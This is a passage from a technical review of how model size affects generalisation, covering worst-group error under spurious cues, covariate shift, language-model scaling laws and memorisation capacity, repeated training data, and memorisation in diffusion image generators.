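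This mostly agrees with Sagawa and colleagues, who found that ordinary training gives poor worst-group error at every model size. Reweighting, unlike ordinary training, makes small models good on rare groups, but this advantage disappears as models grow past the threshold. Pham and colleagues compared their networks with published results for group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

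| Data | Rarest group in training | Worst-group error, ordinary training | Worst-group error, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 60.5% | 15.4% |
| CelebA | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.6% | 11.7% |
| MultiNLI | Entailed sentences with a negation, 1,483 of 205,357 | 32.5% | 22.3% |

Group DRO needs group labels and heavy regularisation. The gap in the first two rows is far larger than any gain Pham and colleagues got from increasing model size. Their advice to use larger pretrained models makes sense only for engineers who don't know the groups.

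### Balancing the classes

Engineers without group labels can still balance the classes, because they have class labels. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested class balancing on pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They trained the models to completion, without early stopping, so that any harm from overfitting would show. They compared three ways of balancing: removing examples from the larger classes, sampling the smaller classes more often, and weighting the smaller classes more heavily in the loss.

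With a suitable method, worst-group accuracy rose with model size, by up to 12 points among models that interpolated their data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it. The drop was largest on CivilComments, a set of online comments that models must classify as toxic or not. Even with balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once models passed the interpolation threshold, while on Waterbirds and CelebA it kept improving. LaBonte and colleagues don't know why the data sets differ, but they mention the relative quality of the cues as a possible reason.

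They also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of larger models much greater. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group error at every model size but did not change the trend.

Sampling or weighting the smaller class more heavily helped early in training, but over a long run on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the rare group within the smaller class. On CelebA, each blond man appears in training 5.7 times as often as each person without blond hair, and the network eventually memorises those few pictures. This looks like the training-time counterpart of Sagawa and colleagues' result, since in both cases the extra weight stops helping once the model can fit every example. Well-tuned early stopping seemed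 to prevent the collapse.

Removing data avoided this problem on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where the larger class, landbirds, contains its own small group of landbirds on water. Removing some of the larger class's extra examples and sampling the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference gave the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Engineers could choose among the methods by worst-class error instead of worst-group error, which requires group labels. Both measures led to the same choice on all three data sets.

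### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies focus more on the mechanism and the remedies than on model size. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 81.08% on Waterbirds but only 34.41% on one minority group. It also tested attacks that try to tell whether a picture was in the training set. At a false alarm rate of about 3%, pictures from the most affected group were roughly ten times as vulnerable to these attacks as those from groups in which the cue is reliable. This supports the memorisation account, because such attacks work when a network responds differently to its training examples than to new ones.

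Choosing a model by its average error may favor one that relies on a spurious cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on such a cue and its test loss, so using the cue can improve predictions as long as new data resemble the training data. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks tuned for average validation accuracy did consistently badly on minority groups, and worst when the cue was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark.

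Spurious cues still mislead large pretrained models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take both images and text, with 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, on examples in which a spurious cue misleads. Accuracy rose on new kinds of misleading cue and fell on ordinary examples. The two models come from different developers, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of size. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) instead penalises the network's internal features for following the spurious cue. In its analysis of a simple Gaussian model, worst-group error depends on how strongly the model relies on that cue compared with the real one, and extra parameters alone don't determine this balance.

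### Covariate shift

Theoretical results are more favourable under covariate shift, where training and test inputs have different distributions but the relationship between input and label stays the same. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) calculates the effect of covariate shift exactly for normally distributed inputs and a linear true function.

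They begin with ordinary least squares with fewer features than examples. Suppose the training inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along principal direction $i$, and the test inputs have variance $r_i$ along the same direction. With $p$ features, $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the excess error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\cdot\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The first factor is the formula without a shift. Training estimates a coefficient poorly if the inputs vary little in its direction, so extra test variance in that direction increases the error. For example, suppose a third of the directions have variance 2 in training and the rest have 0.5, for an average of 1. If the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the average ratio of test to training variance is $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac23\times2=1.5$, so the error is 50% higher even though the average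 input variance is the same. A shift that moves variance from the low-variance directions to the high-variance ones lowers the error.

The main results concern the random-features network that Mei and Montanari had studied without a shift. Past the interpolation threshold, with no ridge penalty, error on both shifted and unshifted data falls as the network gets wider. The two errors also lie on a straight line:

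$$E_{\text{shifted}}=E_0+c\,E_{\text{unshifted}},$$

where $E_0$ and $c$ do not depend on the width. For a harmful shift that leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, $c$ is at least 1. The gap between the two errors is then $E_0+(c-1)E_{\text{unshifted}}$, which shrinks as the unshifted error falls, so a wider network is both more accurate and less affected by the shift. Real classifiers show similar lines. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite a finding that each point of accuracy gained on CIFAR-10 tends to bring 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set.

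Regularisation is harder to tune under a shift. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the best ridge penalty for the shifted data at each width, the peak in test error disappeared. Engineers normally have only unshifted data, and choosing the penalty for that data left a peak under severe shifts, away from the interpolation threshold. For extremely wide networks, the best penalty was the same for every shift of equal scale, so this difficulty decreases with width.

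This does not contradict Sagawa and colleagues, because a spurious correlation breaks the assumption that the relationship between input and label is fixed. When the bird in a picture is hard to make out, a water background makes "waterbird" the better guess in the training data, but that guess is wrong for landbirds on water. Tripuraneni and colleagues also draw the true coefficients at random, with the same variance in every direction, so their model has no cue that predicts the label in training and then reverses under the shift.

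### Groups that follow different rules

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied two groups with the same distribution of inputs but different linear rules, $\beta_1$ for the majority and $\beta_0$ for the minority. With a majority share $\pi$ and unlimited data, the best linear rule for a model that can't distinguish the groups is $\pi\beta_1+(1-\pi)\beta_0$. Its error on the minority is $\pi^2\|\beta_1-\beta_0\|^2$. If the rules are exact opposites of length 1 and the majority makes up 80% of the data, that error is $0.64\times4=2.56$. Subsampling to equal shares lowers it to 1, the same error as always predicting zero.

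In regression with random features, widening the network past the threshold lowered minority error or left it unchanged, even when the two groups' rules were opposites. In plain linear regression with little noise, over-parameterisation increased minority error. In classification with random features, it reduced minority error if the angle between the two rules was acute and increased it if the angle was obtuse. The abstract's claim that over-parameterisation always improves minority performance therefore holds only for regression with random features. The classification result is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, since a cue that points the wrong way for the minority widens the angle between the two rules.

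Maity and colleagues warn against using extra parameters to help minority groups, and regard subsampling and group DRO as far more effective. When the groups are alike, however, subsampling discards useful data, and in very wide networks it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Corrupted and altered images

For natural changes to pictures, such as blur or a different artistic style, the broadest recent comparison by size is Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Despite the title, none of its alterations are tailored to the model under test. The researchers took 36 public image models and altered the test pictures in six ways:

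- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two sets of geometric patterns laid over the picture
- inserted objects
- ImageNet-C, a collection of corruptions such as noise and blur
- ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions

They measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, and averaged it over the six categories. Their fitted line for this failure rate, in per cent, is

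$$141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

For 100 million parameters the logarithm is 8, so the line gives $141.18-107.12=34.1\%$. For 1 billion it gives $141.18-120.51=20.7\%$. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the result by another 13.4 points. This can't continue indefinitely, because the line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

Individual models lie far from the line. The line predicts a rate of 30.1% for SwinV2-L, which has 198 million parameters, but the measured rate was 16.8%. For DINOv2-G, the best model in the study, with 1.14 billion parameters, the line predicts 19.9%, but the measured rate was 10.3%. Differences in design and training can therefore matter about as much as a tenfold difference in size.

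Larger public models also tend to be trained on more data, and across the 36 models the correlation between size and number of training images was 0.59. In a fit with both variables, each tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a gain of 12.53 points, and each tenfold increase in images with a gain of only 0.46. This is weak evidence that data hardly matter, because a carefully selected image counts the same as a random one from the web. Among models of the same design from the CLIP family, which learn from images with captions, those trained on more images were almost always more robust. Architecture, image resolution and training method also differ between models, and a fit to 36 models can't hold all of them fixed.

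The DINOv2 family gives a cleaner comparison, because Zimmerli and colleagues list the same 142 million training images for all four sizes, from 22.8 million to 1.14 billion parameters. Robustness improved with size there too. Even this comparison reveals little about double descent, because most of the 36 models are smaller than Belkin and colleagues' estimated threshold for ImageNet and were trained on more images than ImageNet contains. Their falling failure rates are probably part of the first descent.

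## Large language, vision and image-generating models

Large language models have billions of parameters, but most train on far more text than they could memorise, so they are still in the first descent and their test loss falls smoothly as they grow. Test loss can rise again when the training text is scarce or repetitive. Image generators, by contrast, become more likely to copy their training images as their capacity grows.

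### Loss in the scaling studies

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. On the full training set of about 22 billion tokens, the loss fell in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size therefore lowered the loss by about 5%, and the trend had no bump. Each run processed about 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the set. The researchers saw no overfitting except possibly in the largest models. Their law for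 smaller training sets uses the loss after early stopping, which hides most peaks.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues later used for robust image classifiers, $L=E+A/N^\alpha+B/D^\beta$, where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the unpredictability of text itself. When they held the total computation fixed and increased $N$, the loss fell and then rose. This looks like the classical U-shaped curve but has a different cause. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with the same computation a model with twice the parameters can be trained on only half the tokens.

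For image classifiers, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that the error on ImageNet follows $aC^{-b}+c$ over more than two orders of magnitude of computation $C$. The constant $c$ means that even an infinitely large model would make some mistakes. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) studied models that work through problems by generating images frame by frame. A power law fitted to models with 7.6 million to 130 million parameters predicted the error of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2% on text tasks and 8% on a curve-tracing task.

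These smooth curves are weaker evidence against a peak than they look. The vision study plots only the best combination of model shape and training time at each level of computation, which leaves out any run that overfitted. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) also keeps only the lowest error at each scale. It then fits a formula in which error can only fall as computation grows, so the fitted curve cannot show a peak, whatever the data.

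The same model can also show both a power law and a peak. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) analyses a model whose loss falls as a power of the parameter count when parameters are scarce, and as a power of the amount of data when data are scarce. Between these regimes, near the interpolation threshold, the loss peaks sharply. The peak comes from fitting without regularisation and is not part of the scaling law. A scaling study would miss such a peak if all its models had too few parameters to reach the threshold.

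### Tokens per parameter

Most published language models are in that position. The first four rows below use figures from Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla to test their law. The last row uses the Llama 3 figure from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
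| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |

The low ratios at the top date from when developers followed Kaplan and colleagues, who advised using most extra computation to make models larger. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that advice led to GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a quarter the size of Gopher, outperformed it after training with the same amount of computation. Developers have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, partly because small models are cheaper to run.

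If each training token counts as one condition the model must satisfy, Chinchilla has 20 conditions per parameter and can't fit them all. Belkin and colleagues instead multiply the number of examples by the number of possible answers, which puts Chinchilla much further below the size needed to fit its training data.

This argument fails for MT-NLG, which has more parameters than training tokens, but there is a second reason not to expect a peak. When a run reads each token only once, every token is new when the model predicts it, so the loss on it is already a test loss. Hoffmann and colleagues use the training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss for this reason. Memorising a token can't lower the training loss unless the token appears again. The peak in linear regression arises because the model must reproduce the noise in every label, and training in a single pass doesn't require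 the model to do this.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* suggests that regularisation may explain the missing peak in test error. For runs like Chinchilla's, fresh data is the simpler explanation, because it leaves little overfitting for regularisation to prevent.

### How much text a model can store

A more direct way to locate the threshold is to measure how much a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style Transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 11 bits of information. They measured how much a network had memorised by how many fewer bits it needed to encode the training set after training, since random tokens have no pattern that could help to predict them.

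The saving grew with the size of the data set until it reached a plateau roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network with 1.06 million parameters stored about 3.75 million bits, and one with 6.86 million stored about 25 million. Morris and colleagues estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the estimate only to 3.8 bits. These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

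The linear growth seems more general than the number of bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on another family of Transformers and also found roughly linear growth, but with only 0.8 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could hold about 252 billion bits. If each of its 1.4 trillion training tokens contained only 2 bits that no general pattern could predict, memorising the whole training set would take 2.8 trillion bits, about eleven times the model's capacity.

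Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text after carefully removing duplicates. Memorisation of specific passages increased with model size and decreased with the amount of text. Double descent in the test loss began where the information in the training set exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a network unable to store its examples separately has to share information between them, which produces general patterns. Henighan and colleagues' toy model similarly switched from storing examples to learning general patterns, and its peak was also sample-wise.

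A larger model can memorise more, but whether it memorises a given passage depends on how much other text it is trained on. Morris and colleagues tested this with attacks that predict whether a passage was in the training set. On a GPT-2 model with 1.56 billion parameters, the attack scored 96 out of 100 after training on a small data set, but 55 when the data set was nine times larger, where guessing would score 50. Their fitted law predicts that such attacks fail on an average passage once there are 100 or more training tokens per parameter. This prediction may not apply to passages that occur many times in the training data.

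### Repeated text

Web text contains many duplicates, even after filtering, and a model trained on the same passage hundreds of times can memorise it. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested how this repetition affects everything else the model learns. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of these were unique and the other 10% came from a smaller pool of text, repeated as often as needed. They varied the size of this pool.

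Repeating part of the training data did little harm when the number of repeats was very small or very large, but severe harm in between. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times, which raised the test loss nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. The damage peaked roughly where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, as it would at an interpolation threshold. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss fell, rose and fell again within a single run. When 50% were repeats, it had a long plateau instead of the rise.

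Repeated data did more damage to skills that depend on general patterns than to average loss. Hernandez and colleagues tested how well models could copy a paragraph that appeared several times in their input. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their test loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller.

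Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training budgets closer to current practice. They used six models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, made most of the comparisons at 20 tokens per parameter, and again drew 10% of tokens from repeats. In every set of runs, the loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a run without repeats.

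| Parameters | Worst number of repeats | Size of repeated pool | Computation wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens | 33% |

The last column compares each run with a run on unique text that reaches the same loss. A small rise in loss wastes a lot of computation because loss falls slowly as computation increases. The percentages depend on a curve with three constants fitted to six points, so the shape of the effect is better established than its size.

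Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the pool uses up much of the model's capacity. The capacity measurements make that doubtful for the newer runs. At 4 bits per token, storing 4.5 million tokens would take 18 million bits, about 1.5% of what a 344-million-parameter model can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. The same estimate gives 14% for Hernandez and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model.

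Chudnovsky and colleagues offer another explanation, based on linear regression. As in the weak-feature model, the features that their fit leaves out act as noise. The noise in separate examples partly cancels, but every copy of an example carries the same noise, so repeating the example gives that noise more weight without cancelling it. A few repeats add little weight. Many repeats of a tiny pool of examples distort the fit in only a few directions. The fit is worst in between, when the pool is large enough to affect many directions and repeated often enough to distort them. The calculation does not depend on the Transformer design.

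### Scarce text

Developers are also running out of new high-quality text, so they train models on the same data several times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) studied an extreme case with only 200 million training tokens and no limit on computation. With standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model began to overfit after enough passes through the data. Larger models didn't help much. Even with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

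The main problem was too little weight decay. The usual value is 0.1, but the best was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of training passes were all tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters per token. This matches the theorem that tuned ridge regression never gets worse as the model grows, and is the closest evidence that the theorem's conclusion also holds for language models.

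The fitted law for the loss was $3.43+0.05/N^{1.02}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters. It gives 3.78 at 150 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion, so it predicts almost no gain from making the model even larger. The limit of 3.43 is uncertain because Kim, Kotha and colleagues fitted the law's three constants to only four model sizes. Averaging the outputs of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below that limit. Much of the remaining loss therefore probably comes from variance between training runs, as it did in image classifiers near the threshold. An eight-model average takes a lot of compute to run, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate it kept 83% of the gain.

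Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition over hundreds of runs, with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes. In its simplest form, their law adds a penalty to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

$$P\cdot R\cdot\frac{N}{U},$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of passes after the first and $P$ a fitted constant. Doubling either the size or the number of extra passes doubles the penalty. For one budget with 250 million unique tokens, the original formula recommended 280 million parameters and 12 passes, while a fuller version of the new law recommended 700 million parameters and 5 passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) of 22.9 compared with 25.3.

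Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%. It also raised the loss of models that saw each token once, so strong weight decay is worth using only when the data repeat. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that their law can't describe double descent, because its penalty keeps growing with $N$. The law's close fit suggests that any second descent occurs beyond the sizes they tested, or that their settings prevent it.

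Repeating training data does less harm when the data set is larger. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained language models for 100 passes on 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens and found that the number of useful passes increased with the amount of text. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) replaces the Hoffmann formula with one that allows for overfitting and separates the examples seen from the unique examples available. The new formula predicted the results of larger runs well for Transformers, image classifiers and scientific models.

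Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small specialised data set, so a large model has far more parameters than examples. That alone doesn't seem to produce a peak in test error. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that error after transfer to a new image task fell gradually as the model grew. A model pretrained on related data starts with features that already explain most of the labels, which may be why its size does no harm.

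### Why image generators memorise

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training takes an image $x$ with $d$ colour values, adds random noise $\xi$ to get

$$y=e^{-t}x+\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,\xi,\qquad \Delta_t=1-e^{-2t},$$

and teaches a network to predict $\xi$ from $y$, with squared error as the loss. A larger $t$ means more noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Since training is a regression problem, one might expect very large networks to overfit benignly, as some linear models do. In practice, large diffusion models that train for too long reproduce their training images.

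In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the number of noise draws per image. In normal training, the network sees fresh noise each time it returns to an image. Urfin and colleagues instead gave each of $n$ images $m$ fixed noise draws, making $nm$ training pairs. Ordinary regression corresponds to $m=1$ and normal diffusion training to a large $m$, about 2,000 for two well-known image generators.

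They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, on 512 to 8,192 grey-scale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. The networks had from about 29,000 to 240 million parameters and trained for 2 million steps without weight decay. They also solved the random-features model exactly, with $p$ hidden units. When training runs to completion with almost no regularisation, its test loss has four stages:

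- Up to about $p=n$, test loss falls as the model grows.
- From $p=n$ to $p=nm$, it rises.
- At $p=nm$, it peaks, and the training loss reaches zero.
- Past the peak, it falls to a plateau that is higher than the first minimum.

The peak is where Belkin and colleagues' counting rule predicts. Each hidden unit has $d$ trainable weights, one for each pixel to predict, so there are $pd$ weights for $nmd$ target values. The U-Nets also peaked near $nmd$ parameters, which is about 16.8 million with 2,048 images, 8 noise draws and 1,024 pixels. Urfin and colleagues don't expect the rule to hold for every architecture, because neighbouring targets are correlated and convolutional networks reuse their weights.

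Past the peak, the fitted function becomes well behaved, but it approximates the wrong target. If the network saw every possible noise draw on the training images, its best strategy would be to assume that the clean image is one of those $n$ images. The best estimate of the clean image is then a weighted average of them, with weights proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-e^{-t}x_i\|^2}{2\Delta_t}\right)$$

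for training image $x_i$. With little noise, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight, and the network returns that image.

For example, suppose that images have one pixel, real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the training set contains only 0 and 1, and the network receives a noisy value of 0.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the right estimate is about 0.4, but the rule above gives almost exactly 0. If the standard deviation is 1, the rule gives 0.475, close to the right estimate of about 0.49. (Both cases ignore the factor $e^{-t}$.) Urfin and colleagues likewise found that the plateau was higher when there was less noise.

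They confirmed the explanation by measuring the loss with new noise on both the training images and new images. Large networks had very low loss on the training images and high loss on the new ones. The variance peaked at the threshold and then fell, as in ordinary regression. The bias started to grow near $p=n$ and levelled off at a high value. Extra capacity can't remove this bias because it comes from the training objective. With $m=1$, the random-features model overfitted benignly, with its lowest test loss past the peak, but overfitting already did visible harm at $m=2$.

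Normal training uses so many noise draws that practical diffusion models are too small to reach the peak. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, 2,000 draws and 3,072 colour values, the counting rule puts the peak at about 307 billion parameters. Below that size, a fully trained model can get worse as it grows. This fits an earlier study by Marion and Wu, who drew fresh noise at every step and saw no peak in test loss as model size increased.

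Early stopping is a better remedy than reducing the number of noise draws. With early stopping, U-Nets trained on more draws generated better faces, up to about 16 draws. Stopping each network at its lowest test loss also removed the peak, and test loss then fell steadily with network size. An early-stopped large network beat every fully trained smaller one. Early stopping works because the time a network needs to learn the general pattern stays about the same as the data set grows, while the time it needs to memorise the images grows in proportion to their number. In the random-features model, a ridge penalty tuned for each size had the same effect as early stopping.

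Urfin and colleagues measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. For the early-stopped networks, FID still showed double descent as size grew, but in one of them it kept improving long after test loss had started to rise. FID doesn't penalise copying, so a model that reproduced its training images would score well. To avoid memorisation, it is therefore better to choose the stopping point by test loss or check generated images against the training set.

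The experiments use one dataset of small greyscale images and networks much smaller than commercial image generators. The argument about the training objective doesn't depend on scale, but how long a generator can safely train varies with its size, so only experiments on large generators can show how long they can train.
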